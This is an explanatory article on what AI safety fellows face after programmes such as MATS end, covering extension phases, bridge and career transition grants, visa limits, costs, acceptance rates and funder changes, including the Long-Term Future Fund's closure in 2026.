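# Extension phases, bridge funding and career transition after AI safety fellowships

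## What happens when a safety fellowship ends

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Many people enter the field through a fellowship, a programme that pays them to work full-time on a research project with an experienced mentor. Participants are called fellows (older documents often say "scholars"). They are first admitted to a mentored period called the main phase, which usually lasts 9 to 12 weeks.

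One of the best-known programmes is MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security), a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London. It had 98 fellows and 57 mentors in summer 2025. Applicants do not need previous experience in AI safety. Two AI companies run longer programmes. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, for four months each, and the pilot fellowship that OpenAI (2026) announced in April runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Each of these programmes ends on a set date, even if the research is unfinished or the fellow has no position to move to.

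### The last day

By the end of a fellowship, a fellow usually has some results, a talk or poster about them, a mentor who has watched them work, and many new contacts in the field. Most of the support for the work then stops. At MATS, the autumn 2026 fellows had $5,000 a month to live on and another $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals, travel and a desk. They also had research management, which is regular coaching and project support from programme staff, separate from the mentor's scientific advice. A fellow with unfinished experiments loses the computing budget and the free housing at the same time.

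Mentors have less time too. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* programme page, fellows should expect at least an hour a week with their mentor during the main phase. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, the programme's own account of 36 fellows who stayed on for four more months, describes mentor support in that period as usually less frequent, even though these fellows had a formal arrangement to continue. Most mentors also have research jobs. Since MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026, mentors who take part in consecutive cohorts also have new fellows to supervise within about seven weeks.

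Some fellows also lose the right to stay in the country. Non-Americans can come to Berkeley on a J-1, a visa for exchange visitors. The US Forest Service's *Length of Stay in the USA & 30-Day Grace Period*, written for that agency's own visitors, says that all programme activity and work must stop on the end date in the visitor's papers. The visitor then has 30 days to leave. Anyone who wants to extend the programme or transfer to another must arrange it before the end date, so a job offer that arrives even a week late may be of little use. Going to London instead won't solve the problem for everyone, because MATS doesn't offer visa support there, according to its *Frequently asked questions*.

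### What fellows do next

The usual next steps are these:

- An extension phase, a further funded period for which fellows apply in order to continue research they began in the main phase. At MATS it lasts 6 to 12 months, and most of those who apply get in.
- A bridge grant, which is money paid to an individual to keep working between a fellowship and the next job, degree or grant.
- A job at an AI company, a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, or a smaller research organisation. A few fellows start an organisation instead.
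- A degree, most often a PhD.
- A second fellowship, with the same programme or another.
- Independent research, meaning safety research on grants or savings with no employer.
- A return to earlier work, for example in software engineering.
- Unemployment. The retrospective on the spring 2024 extension found some of its fellows without paid work five months after it ended.

These steps overlap. An independent researcher may well be living on a bridge grant, and an extension only postpones the choice among the other steps. The same step can also be one fellow's first choice and another's fallback. When EA Funds, a charitable grantmaker, launched its Transformative AI Fund in 2026, it said that applicants who cannot get money in time might fall back on a PhD or a secure job that does less good. But two fellows in the retrospective's survey had named academia as their first choice and went on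 to it.

### Four kinds of support

Programmes and funders offer four main kinds of help at this point, and each answers a different shortage.

An extension phase mainly gives fellows more time. They continue the same project, usually with the same mentor, on a much looser schedule. MATS's job advert *Extension Program Manager* (2026) gives the extension two purposes besides a good working environment: finishing the research and providing "a structured bridge into full-time safety work". MATS extensions also include a stipend, housing, computing and research management, so they relieve several shortages at once, which will make it hard to tell later which part helped.

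Bridge grants provide only money, so recipients must arrange everything else themselves. Few funders have a scheme under that name. They mostly offer career transition grants, which support a move into safety work. These are also open to people who never held a fellowship, but a departing fellow can use one as a bridge. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants*, from an organisation better known for its AI safety courses, pay for a period of full-time work. Recipients give weekly progress updates, have regular check-ins, and return the remaining money if they find a job partway through. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, from the large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, also covers degrees and unpaid internships.

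In an introduction, a mentor, research manager or grantmaker writes to someone who is hiring, or who might supervise or collaborate with the fellow, and vouches for the fellow or at least explains who they are. Introductions cost almost nothing and happen largely in private messages, so they leave much less of a record than grants do.

The main benefit of career fairs is that fellows learn who is hiring, when, and whether they sponsor visas, which people can still lack information about after months in the field. Employers describe the roles they expect to fill and what they look for, and fellows can question several of them in an afternoon. Fellows also make some contacts. Near the end of the spring 2024 extension, 16 fellows answered a survey about their plans. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* found that most of them were unsure of their direction, for instance whether to do a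 PhD or try for an industry lab, and worried about how much experience employers would demand.

### Why ten weeks is too short

Fellows have less time for research in a main phase than its length suggests. In the MATS projects that Anthropic researchers supervise, fellows spend about a week trying out ideas before they state their preferences, and start work on an assigned project in the second week. By the middle of the programme, MATS expects a written report on the project's threat model (how an AI system might cause the harm in question), theory of change and planned outputs. Fellows give a symposium talk at the end. This leaves perhaps six or seven weeks for uninterrupted experiments, in a subject that may be new to the fellow.

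Nearly all the spring 2024 fellows who stayed on said they did so because, after ten weeks, they had only begun to build momentum and were far from publishable results. This is good evidence that many projects overrun, but it doesn't show how many, because fellows who finished on time had less reason to stay and so were less likely to be asked.

Conferences and employers set their own dates, and conferences matter because a paper is what a newcomer can most easily show an employer. MATS had advertised for extension managers by 30 May 2026 and kept applications open until 27 August, almost thirteen weeks later, although people who applied by the end of June had priority and could start as early as July. Getting onto a fellowship can be just as slow. Applications to OpenAI's fellowship closed on 3 May, and the company promised to notify successful applicants by 25 July. Larkin (2026) writes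 in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, a personal guide to ways into the field, that the most useful thing to understand is that programmes run on yearly or half-yearly cycles with short application windows, and that many winter cohorts have already closed by October.

A fellow who applies for jobs in week four loses research time and has little to show employers. If the fellow waits until the results are presentable, most of the hiring round falls after the stipend ends.

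The main phase of the autumn 2026 MATS cohort, for example, ran from 28 September to 4 December. The table lists these dates alongside the next dates for MATS and Anthropic's fellowship, the response times promised by two funders, and the timetable of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. ICML's organisers have not yet confirmed the submission deadlines for 2027.

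| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 6 September 2026 | MATS closes applications for its winter 2027 cohort |
| 28 September | The autumn main phase begins |
| 18 October | Last day to apply to Anthropic for its January cohort |
| 4 December | The autumn main phase ends |
| 17 December | MATS opens applications for summer 2027 |
| About 18 December | The extension phase begins; BlueDot would typically answer an application sent on 4 December |
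| 3 January 2027 | The 30 days of grace end for a J-1 holder whose papers ran to 4 December |
| About 15 January | Coefficient Giving aims to have reviewed an application sent on 4 December |
| 19 January | The winter cohort at MATS begins |
| 22 January | Full papers are due at ICML |
| 3 May | ICML announces its decisions |
| 1 June | The summer cohort at MATS begins |

A fellow who wanted to go straight into another MATS cohort had to apply three weeks before the first one started. Anthropic's deadline for January fell in the third week of the main phase. A fellow who missed both deadlines and wants a second MATS fellowship now has to wait almost six months for it to begin.

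Finishing the paper is a more immediate problem. ICML's deadline falls seven weeks after the fellowship's last day, which gives fellows on an extension comfortable time to finish but leaves the others working unpaid. ICML's decision comes about five months after the last day, but the wait matters less because fellows can post a finished paper online for employers to read before then. OpenAI's fellows are better placed to meet the deadline because their programme continues for two weeks after it, though their stipends will also end before ICML's decision.

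The gap may be only a couple of weeks if the fellow applies for a quick grant by the last day of the fellowship and receives it.

### Would they have found work anyway?

The main question here is whether this support changes which fellows get a placement or goes to those who would have got one anyway.

A placement is a paid position after the fellowship. Sources define this differently, so each figure needs a note on whether it counts independent research, degrees and further fellowships. The spring 2024 retrospective counts fellows as employed if they are paid for professional work of any kind, at a company, a university or another programme, so a funded PhD or a second fellowship qualifies. Other figures measure whether alumni work in AI safety. MATS, for example, reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work on AI alignment, transparency and security. A former fellow with an ordinary software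 job would count under the first measure but not the second.

Neither kind of number measures the effect of the support. That requires knowing the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same person without it. Nobody can observe this directly, and fellows who went without support are an imperfect stand-in because the two groups differed beforehand. A MATS fellow needs a strong project and a mentor's endorsement to get an extension, and employers value both. If extension fellows later do better, part of the difference may be a selection effect, meaning that it comes from who received the support rather than from the support itself.

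The bias can also be in the opposite direction. A fellow who has a job offer by week nine doesn't need a bridge grant, and Coefficient Giving says it may turn down promising people who have equivalent money from elsewhere. Grant holders may therefore include fewer of the most employable fellows, which could make a useful grant look ineffective in a simple comparison. Which bias is larger probably differs between extensions and grants.

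BlueDot asks applicants to explain what its money would change, and accepts that this may be the timing or ambition of a move they would have made anyway. Bryce Cai, a startup founder whom Coefficient Giving paid to explore a move into AI safety, estimated afterwards that without the grant he would have made the move several months later. This is one person's guess about his own life, made to his funder, but a yes-or-no count of placements would miss such an effect. It would also miss that support might let someone hold out for a better job.

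*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni, does not establish what proportion would have entered the field without a fellowship, and reports that several programme leaders badly want to know. Records of alumni also tend to become sparser over time. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026), an essay by a resident at Constellation, a shared office for safety organisations in Berkeley, argues that the field has decent systems for bringing people in but much weaker ones for noticing how they fare. For example, someone who takes a safety job and burns out within six months would still count as a success if outcomes were recorded only at three months.

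## How extension phases select, pay and house fellows

MATS has changed the rules of its extension phase several times since 2023. The change in who had to find the funding mattered most to fellows.

### From a grant of one's own to a funded place

MATS offered its winter 2023-24 cohort a four-month extension, from 1 April to 26 July 2024, in London by default. Admission depended mainly on a mentor's endorsement and on whether the fellow raised money from an outside funder. MATS also considered the research plan each fellow wrote halfway through the main phase. Ten former fellows marked these plans out of 100, and the median was 76.

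The money usually came from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that makes grants to individuals, or from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). MATS valued these grants partly because someone outside the programme had assessed the research. That outside assessment seems to have been close to decisive for admission. Thirty fellows won money from the Long-Term Future Fund for the extension and five more had arrived with grants they could use, so 35 had funding, and MATS admitted 36 from the cohort. According to MATS's *Program Overview* for summer 2024, fellows with money from the fund would continue into the extension, pending a review by their mentor.

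For the winter 2026 cohort, MATS allowed extensions of four to six months. Midway through the main phase, fellows had to secure extension funding that covered housing, daily expenses and a desk. MATS ran workshops on grant applications, but fellows answered to their funders for their research progress.

Soon afterwards MATS took over the fundraising. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, a call that closed on 18 January 2026, promised a "fully-funded" extension of 6 to 12 months. Fellows in the autumn 2026 cohort who are accepted for an extension receive six months by default and can later apply for another six. MATS arranges $7,680 a month for their stipend and housing and $8,000 a month for computing. It decides who gets an extension based on the mentor's evaluation and its own review of the proposed research.

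### What fellows gained and lost

Under the new system, fellows no longer have to apply for a grant when they have few results to show. It also removes a source of delay. The spring 2024 extension had already begun when MATS published its first account of the cohort, but two of the 50 applicants were still waiting for a decision.

On the other hand, a fellow whom MATS turns down now loses the money, the desk and the research manager together. Under the old rules an outside funder made the grant, so a fellow with funding could at least ask that funder to support the same work outside MATS. Fellows also get less practice at raising money, which matters to anyone who later becomes an independent researcher. In the main phase of the winter 2023-24 programme, MATS modelled the research plan on the Long-Term Future Fund's application form. At the start of that programme, 69% of fellows felt unconfident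 about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident.

MATS now has to raise money for a whole cohort. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support* (2024) records an early example of this kind of funding, a $709,567 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended in October 2024. The money went to AI Safety Support, which paid MATS stipends at the time, so that up to ten mentors and fellows could continue their research. That is about $71,000 each if all ten places were used. One grant for ten people is less work for a funder than ten separate applications, but the funder then mostly judges the programme, and nobody outside the programme has to judge the individual fellows.

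### What an extension costs

At the full 2026 rates, the stipend and computing for one extension fellow cost $15,680 a month, or $94,080 for six months and $188,160 for twelve. Slightly more than half of this is computing, which some fellows won't use in full (policy research needs little), so actual spending is probably lower. The figures exclude offices, research managers and other staff. MATS says recent extension cohorts have had 70 to 80 fellows, and six months for 80 people would cost up to $7.5 million.

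The fellow's own share is $46,080 for six months, which has to cover rent. According to *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open*, fellows in the winter 2027 main phase will get $6,400 a month plus housing and meals. In the extension, at the current rate, they would get $1,280 a month more but have to find their own housing. In Berkeley or London, that would probably lower their standard of living.

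The computing budget could change too. Technical fellows in the winter 2027 main phase can spend up to $16,000 a month on compute. In the announcement, MATS promises extension fellows only "continued compute support". If it gave them the same $16,000 a month, a six-month extension would cost $142,080.

An extension pays less than a good job. Anthropic pays even its fellows $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month, which is more than twice the MATS rate. A MATS fellow who has an attractive offer in week ten therefore has a strong reason to take it, so extension fellows, like grant holders, may include fewer of the most employable people.

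### Why London became the hub

Immigration rules were a major reason London became the default. Before MATS offered J-1 visas, foreign fellows came to Berkeley either under the visa waiver, which allows 90 days, or on a B-1 business visa, which allows up to 180. The winter 2023-24 main phase began on 8 January, so a fellow who stayed in the United States until the extension ended on 26 July would have been there for 200 days, longer than either route allows.

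In Britain, the fellow could start a new visitor allowance. Visitors can usually stay for up to six months, according to the government's guidance, *Visit the UK as a Standard Visitor*, so a four-month extension fitted within one visit. Under *Immigration Rules Appendix Visitor*, visiting researchers may conduct research independently.

The longer extension doesn't fit within a standard UK visit, because the first six months use up the whole visit and the six-month continuation goes beyond it. To stay longer as a visiting academic, a person must usually have a PhD and currently work in the same field at an academic institution overseas, according to *Visit the UK as a Standard Visitor*. Only 10% of the winter 2023-24 fellows had a PhD. MATS now provides J-1 visas for Berkeley, so London's former advantage has shrunk for fellows who want a full year but don't have the right to live in Britain.

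London also had a suitable office, the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which opened in September 2023 as a shared workplace for individual researchers and small safety organisations. Its founding team, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, argued that London was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices. They also had departing fellows partly in mind, because they had seen many strong people finish MATS and still struggle to find a safety job. The team included Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, who also run MATS, which helps explain why the extension moved in almost as soon as the office opened.

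Residents at LISA get a desk they can use at any hour, lunch and dinner, and help with immigration and accommodation. They also work near possible employers and collaborators. LISA has housed Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and several other training programmes. In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, Henry Sleight of MATS writes that the 2023 extension would have been impossible without the office. He reports that one fellow took a job at a member organisation and several others started research projects with people there. His account deserves somewhat less weight because he was on LISA's advisory board and was writing for its publicity, though one hire among 26 extension fellows is a modest claim.

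LISA charged long-term residents for desks at rates that depended on their circumstances, and in spring 2024 it invoiced each extension fellow separately, which made extra work for everyone. It later received £1,268,000 for general support, according to Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025). MATS now has its own London office, in Central Street, and was hiring the office's first community manager when it published *Community Manager (London)* (2026).

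Time zones also made London attractive to some fellows, since those with mentors in or near Britain can get answers the same morning. But fellows who move from Berkeley to London while their mentors stay in California have to work across an eight-hour time difference, when mentors are already giving them less time.

### Working from Berkeley or remotely

Many fellows worked elsewhere even when London was the default. Of the 36 people on the spring 2024 extension, about 20 initially planned to work from LISA in London, but the final number was closer to 16. Four worked at FAR Labs, a shared office in Berkeley, and the remaining 16 or so worked remotely. Of those who had signed up for a London desk, 17% spent little or no time there.

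Fellows who stay in Berkeley can keep the contacts they made during the main phase and are close to many of the researchers and companies they hope to work for. FAR Labs also ran a weekly seminar. Visas were the main obstacle to staying there in 2024, though some fellows who already lived elsewhere in the United States preferred to stay at home.

MATS allows fellows to work remotely if their mentor endorses it. This suits people with families or visa problems, and $7,680 a month goes much further in a cheap city than in either hub. But remote fellows have less company, and they might have to search for vacancies that an extension fellow in London would hear about in conversation. In 2024 MATS didn't usually pay for desks in other offices, although some remote fellows got access to shared ones. Fellows later asked MATS to help remote participants meet people.

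### How selective is an 80% acceptance rate?

MATS accepts about 80% of the fellows who apply for an extension. This is not the share of the whole cohort that stays on, although MATS advertised in May 2026 that "over 80% of fellows" receive an extension. By August, *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open* gave the figure as more than 80% of candidates who apply.

In the winter 2023-24 cohort, 50 of the 63 fellows applied for an extension and 36 got in. MATS therefore accepted 72% of applicants, but only 57% of the cohort extended. The 14 applicants who did not get a place seem to include the two whose applications were still pending at the first count. Another 13 fellows did not apply, so 27 people, or 43% of the cohort, left without an extension.

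It is unclear why the 13 fellows did not apply. Nearly half the cohort were students, so some presumably had a course to go back to, and others may have had a job. But fellows who had failed to raise money, or who knew that their mentor would not endorse an application, also had little reason to apply. The acceptance rate does not reflect this selection because it happened before MATS saw an application.

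A larger share of fellows now stays for the extension, approximately 75% according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. If this figure and the 80% acceptance rate describe the same cohorts, about 94% of fellows apply (0.75 divided by 0.80), compared with 79% in winter 2023-24. This is a rough estimate, because both inputs are rounded and MATS doesn't say which cohorts they cover. It suggests that the increase owes more to fellows applying than to MATS becoming more lenient, as one would expect once fellows no longer needed their own grant. In its advert for extension managers, MATS says that it selects extension fellows from "the strongest main-program fellows", which overstates how selective it is, since about three-quarters of fellows stay.

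### What a mentor's endorsement can tell MATS

Halfway through the winter 2023-24 main phase, MATS asked mentors how strongly they believed each fellow should receive further support to continue AI safety research. The average rating was 8.1 on a scale where 10 meant very strongly, 5 meant a moderate preference, and 1 meant it would be fine if the fellow stopped.

An average that high leaves limited room for low scores. Suppose that a share *p* of fellows scored 5 or less. The average is highest when all of them scored exactly 5 and everyone else scored 10, so

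5*p* + 10(1 − *p*) ≥ 8.1, which gives *p* ≤ 0.38.

At most 38% of the fellows whom mentors rated can have scored 5 or below, and the share would be that high only if every other fellow scored 10. The true share was almost certainly much smaller. But 43% of the cohort went without an extension, so at least a few of those people, and probably many, had a mentor who wanted them to continue.

A missing endorsement can still identify a fellow whose project has collapsed or whose mentor doesn't want to keep working with them. Endorsements are much less useful for ranking the other fellows, because each mentor sees only a few and has no common standard for comparing them. Endorsing a fellow also takes little effort and may bring the mentor six more months of help with their own research.

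More specific questions separated fellows better than general enthusiasm, which mostly didn't vary between them. Mentors thought that 77% of the 56 fellows they assessed could publish a first-author paper at a top conference within a year if they wanted to, that 41% could get an offer from an AI company's safety team, and that 16% could found a research organisation. These are guesses about potential, and a fellow can deserve six more months without being able to found an organisation.

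In 2024, the finer distinctions between fellows probably came from the marks on their research plans and, above all, from the funders' assessments. Outside funders no longer assess each fellow, so these distinctions now depend on how closely MATS reviews the proposed research. An 80% acceptance rate could result from a careful review that finds most proposals good or from a light one.

### Extensions at other programmes

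Pivotal, a nine-week research fellowship based at LISA, has moved quickly towards the MATS model. *Applications open Pivotal 2025 Q3 Research Fellowship* describes extensions only as an option Pivotal was exploring for particularly strong projects. By late 2025, it had funded extensions of up to six months for 70% of the fellows in its latest cohort who applied, according to a listing from Harvard FAS Career Services. In spring 2026, Pivotal reported an acceptance rate of about 90%, with extensions that included mentorship and workspace as well as funding. Cohorts have around 25 fellows, so a 20-percentage-point rise represents five people at most and may not reflect any change in standards.

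Anthropic's job description offers four months "with possible extension" but doesn't specify how long an extension lasts or how it is granted, so a fellow can't plan for one.

Constellation, the shared office in Berkeley that runs the Astra Fellowship, has replaced its separate extension with one five-month programme for everybody, according to its *Astra Fellowship* page. The early 2026 cohort had a main phase from 5 January to 31 March and then an extension until the end of June, according to the same page. Opportunities for Youth (2025), a website that lists openings, said that "high-performing fellows may qualify" for the extension. Constellation pays fellows $8,400 a month, provides up to $15,000 a month for computing, and has a team that helps fellows move into full-time roles.

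The table gives the current terms, with the earlier version of Astra for comparison.

| Programme | Main phase | Extension | Share of applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks | 6 months, then possibly 6 more | About 80% |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks | Up to 6 months | About 90%, earlier 70% |
| Anthropic | 4 months | Possible, terms unspecified | Not published |
| Astra, early 2026 | 3 months | Up to 3 months | Not published |
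| Astra, now | 5 months | None | |
| OpenAI | Nearly 5 months | None | |

The two programmes with no extension have main phases about twice as long as those at MATS and Pivotal. Five months at Astra is shorter than MATS with a six-month extension, but considerably longer than MATS without one.

MATS has also added a step after the extension, a Residency that employs experienced researchers for 6 to 24 months at salaries of $155,000 to $285,000. Applications opened in August 2026. One track is partly for former MATS fellows who are temporarily unable to join a leading AI company. A fellow who completed the twelve-week program, a full extension and a full Residency would spend more than three years at MATS, but few will, because the Residency takes at most 30 people a year and expects a substantial body of work.

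### Select again, or give everyone longer?

The best argument for a selective extension is that a mentor learns much more about a researcher from ten weeks of work than from an application, including how they handle a failed experiment. A programme can admit people who seem promising and save the larger commitment for projects that are making progress. This matters if a few researchers produce most of the value, as MATS believes.

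A short main phase also suits people who can't spare five months. A student can come for the summer and return to university in the autumn, and a software engineer may be able to get ten weeks of leave. Requiring everyone to stay longer would exclude some of these people and keep others in a fellowship after they had found a job.

However, turning down applicants saves MATS a fairly small share of what it would spend on extensions. If 94% of a cohort the size of summer 2025's applied and MATS turned down a fifth of them, it would refuse about 18 people, whose six-month extensions would have cost about $1.7 million at the full 2026 rates. That is a large sum for a charity, but only about a quarter of what MATS would spend on the fellows it accepted. Fellows with other plans don't apply, so they cost nothing whether or not MATS is selective.

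Making everyone compete for extensions also has drawbacks. Fellows have to prepare a second application while they are still trying to get results, and they can't be sure where they will live in a month's time. MATS has also observed that fellows may be reluctant to tell mentors about difficulties, because mentors evaluate them for progression within the programme. A fellow who is stuck in week six needs to tell the mentor, but has a reason to keep quiet when an extension is at stake. It helps that fellows can take problems to research managers first, but the incentive to hide them from mentors remains as long as MATS makes the extension depend on the mentor's approval.

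Fellows who are refused an extension are also likely to have the hardest time after the fellowship ends. They leave with an unfinished project and without their programme's backing, though some may have been unlucky with their project rather than lacking in ability. It is harder to say whether another six months would help them. If a fellow is unsuited to research, an automatic extension could delay a useful decision to leave it.

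The present system is hard to defend when MATS and Pivotal put every applicant through the uncertainty of selection and then accept 80% or 90% of them. They could keep the long extension selective and still give every departing fellow a month or two of pay and desk space, without requiring an endorsement. At MATS's rates, a month of stipend and housing for 18 refused fellows would cost about $138,000. MATS already does something similar for its more senior Residents, who all get four to eight weeks of transition support after the Residency ends.

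## Bridge grants: what funders' records show

A fellow who leaves without an extension can continue the research if somebody else pays for it. Funders have published a good deal about such payments, but few of them are bridge grants in the strict sense, which support a person until a known job starts. One clear example is a $12,000 grant in March 2023 for two months' living expenses, given to a person waiting to join an American think tank. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) list it in *April 2023*, their account of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants from January 2022 onwards. Most departing fellows have no job waiting, so the funder has to guess whether a few more months would lead to one.

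### From application to final report

BlueDot estimates that its application form takes 45 minutes. The form asks for recent achievements, work samples, milestones, a simple budget and an explanation of how the work could reduce catastrophic risks. Staff first check whether another BlueDot scheme would fit better. If the application is promising, they may read a work sample, consult an expert or contact a reference, and they interview some applicants about any remaining doubts. BlueDot and the applicant then agree on the amount, the length and any milestones.

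Coefficient Giving asks for even less writing: a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, half a page of budget, a CV and academic transcripts. It sometimes also consults outside advisers or holds a short video interview. Departing fellows have an advantage over people new to the field because a mentor can vouch for their recent work, unless that mentor wouldn't endorse an extension.

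The Long-Term Future Fund's median response time was 29 days in 2022 and early 2023, longer than BlueDot's usual two weeks but shorter than Coefficient Giving's target of six weeks.

The fund's managers also said they commonly aimed for about 70% of what the person could earn for similar work in industry. They compared this with the request and were more willing to reduce a high request than to raise a low one. Grants don't come with health insurance or an office, and Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, thought self-employed people should get 20% to 40% more than employees to cover insurance, payroll taxes and administration. By his figures, a grant at 70% of industry pay is worth between 50% (0.70 ÷ 1.40) and 58% (0.70 ÷ 1.20) of an industry salary. Someone who could earn $120,000 in industry would get a grant of $84,000 a year, equivalent to a salary of $60,000 to $70,000.

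BlueDot doesn't let recipients hold even a part-time job during the grant. Coefficient Giving is more flexible. It paid Robi Rahman, a data science student at Harvard, for four months of part-time study and internships, including some work for a wildlife charity. A fellow whose best lead is a part-time contract would therefore do better with Coefficient Giving.

When the grant ends, BlueDot's recipients write a short report on what they produced, what they learned, how their plans changed and what they will do next. BlueDot may ask for a follow-up later. If a recipient finds a job, BlueDot takes back unspent money. Coefficient Giving requires recipients to declare any other income, and may then reduce or shorten the grant. A fellow who moves into a well-paid job loses little under either rule, but either could discourage someone from accepting a position that pays less than the grant.

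Access to funding can also depend on where the fellow lives. BlueDot cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, including China, India, Iran and Russia. An Indian fellow who has to return home when a US visa expires would lose access to BlueDot's money around the time it became useful. Coefficient Giving accepts applications from people in any country.

### How much money there has been

The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million in total, between 2017 and its closure in August 2026, according to its parent organisation, EA Funds. Open Philanthropy recommended $6,725,013 for career development and transitions in 2022-24, but doesn't publish the number of recipients. BlueDot's *Grants* gives running totals for its career transition grants and for its rapid grants, which cover requests of up to $20,000. Manifund, a platform that gives chosen experts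 a budget to distribute as they see fit, lists 331 grants made this way in *Where regrantors give*.

| Funder and scheme | Grants | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2017-2026 | More than 820 | Just under $35 million | About $43,000 |
| BlueDot, career transition grants | 84 | $5.3 million | About $63,000 |
| BlueDot, rapid grants | 1,359 | $4.3 million | About $3,200 |
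| Open Philanthropy, career development and transition, 2022-24 | Not published | $6.7 million | Unknown |
| Manifund, experts' grants | 331 | $5.1 million | About $15,400 |

None of these totals measures bridge funding for fellows. The Long-Term Future Fund also paid for organisations, conferences and work on pandemics, and Open Philanthropy's figure includes degrees. The rapid grants can cover living costs, but they average $3,200, so most would support a fellow in London or Berkeley for a few weeks at most.

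The Long-Term Future Fund published a table of its grants from May 2023 to April 2024. Five of the grants from the last two months of that period each paid for four more months of work on MATS projects. They ranged from $15,075 to $62,150, with a median of $30,458. That median is about $7,600 a month, almost exactly what MATS now arranges for every extension fellow's stipend and housing. The fourfold spread may partly reflect differences in computing costs or location, but the fund managers' reluctance to raise low requests probably contributed.

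Six-month grants to continue MATS work also varied in size. The fund gave $32,650 in May 2023, $48,451 in August 2023 and $60,000 in April 2024, each to one person. These three grants are too few to show a trend, particularly since two MATS fellows had already received $48,000 and $50,000 for six months in September 2022.

The fund's acceptance rate fell by more than half over this period. It accepted 54% of applications in late 2021 (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *December 2021*), 50% between January 2022 and April 2023, and 23.7% over the following eleven months (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, *May 2023 to March 2024*, 2024). These figures exclude applications that the fund rejected at first glance. With those included, it accepted 159 of 825 applications in the last period, or 19.3%.

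Thirty MATS fellows won money from the fund. Even if all 50 applicants for the spring 2024 extension had also applied to the fund, their success rate would be 60%, about three times the fund's overall rate. One would expect this if funders trust the selection that MATS and its mentors have already done. Fellows from less well-known programmes may therefore not have had as good a chance.

### One grant or several

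Coefficient Giving's career grants are one-time by default and usually last less than a year, with PhDs as the main exception. But a person can receive more than one grant. Cecil Abungu, a constitutional lawyer, received one in 2020 for a year of research on AI governance and another in late 2021 for a doctorate at Cambridge. Still, a fellow who takes a six-month grant should plan to have other funding or a job by the time it ends.

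The Long-Term Future Fund was more willing to renew grants. Nicky Pochinkov, a MATS fellow, received $50,000 for six months in September 2022 and $71,695 for another twelve months in October 2023. Logan Smith, who works on tools for understanding language models, received $40,000 every six months for two years. For people like them, the grants were more like a salary than a bridge to a job. That can be a good use of money if the research is good, but it makes the fund's list of grants a poor guide to how many people found jobs.

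In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it would assess applications to its career scheme jointly with BlueDot for several weeks, while still making the final decisions itself. Sharing the work should save both funders time, but applicants may get one opinion instead of two. If two funders each accept 20% of applicants and judge independently, someone who applies to both has a 36% chance of at least one grant (1 − 0.8²). If the funders always agree, the chance is 20%. The actual loss is smaller than in this example, because BlueDot still runs its own scheme and the arrangement was temporary.

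### When a funder disappears

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, along with its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund. Some people who had given up other plans because of a Future Fund grant suddenly had no income. Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for help and recommended $753,162 for individuals' career transitions. The number of people who shared this money isn't public, so how much of their loss it replaced is unknown.

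FTX's collapse also hurt people who had never dealt with the company. As money for the field shrank, the Long-Term Future Fund raised its standards at the end of 2022. Bergal and colleagues calculated that 28% of the fund's grants from earlier that year would not have met the new standard. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. By July 2023 the fund was spending about $1 million a month and had slightly less than that in reserve, so it paused roughly the lowest-rated 40% of the grants it still considered worth making. Fellows who finished in summer 2023 therefore had to meet a much higher standard than those who had finished a year earlier.

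Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022. A fellow who applied to both was therefore often asking the same source for money twice, although different people made the decisions.

The Long-Term Future Fund announced its closure on 11 August 2026, though this time it hadn't run out of money. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's lead, Caleb Parikh, writes that he and the other managers wanted to do other things and that the field now has several other funders who make many grants. He also found some grants, such as those to individuals, legally awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses the fund. This helps explain why so few funders offer bridge grants. Paying a person to study at home for six months takes more legal work than a routine payment to a charity, and the sum is smaller.

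The managers kept about $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, and passed about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The fund continued to consider pending applications, and sent them to a new platform, Lightcone Commons, if the applicants had agreed to let other funders see them.

The new fund began with about $1 million. At its spring 2023 rate, its predecessor would have spent that in a month, and at the predecessor's average grant size it would pay for only 23 grants. Individuals can apply at any time, and EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists a typical range of $10,000 to $150,000. However, the fund prefers projects that are just starting, and it is unclear whether that includes finishing a paper from a fellowship. The fund is trying to raise more money, but Giving What We Can, which advises people on charitable giving and is an obvious source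 of donors, has not yet evaluated it and so doesn't recommend it, according to the organisation's *Effective Altruism Funds*.

EA Funds warned that replies would be slow for the first few months and declined to promise a response time until it could meet one. It promised to publish figures in a first quarterly report before the end of 2026. That report doesn't seem to have appeared by early December.

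Lightcone Commons has much more money but a slower timetable. Habryka runs it, and the Long-Term Future Fund expected the platform's first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Evaluators rank the applications, and funders decide which evaluators to follow and split the cost of projects that several of them want to support. Individuals outside the United States can apply. Rounds run about every three months, and applications close two months before results. The first round closed on 22 August, eleven days after the old fund announced its closure, and the second should produce answers around 22 January 2027. A fellow who applied on 4 December, when the autumn main phase at MATS ended, had probably missed the second round and might wait until April. Some applicants will hear sooner, because the platform also lets chosen grantmakers make small grants immediately.

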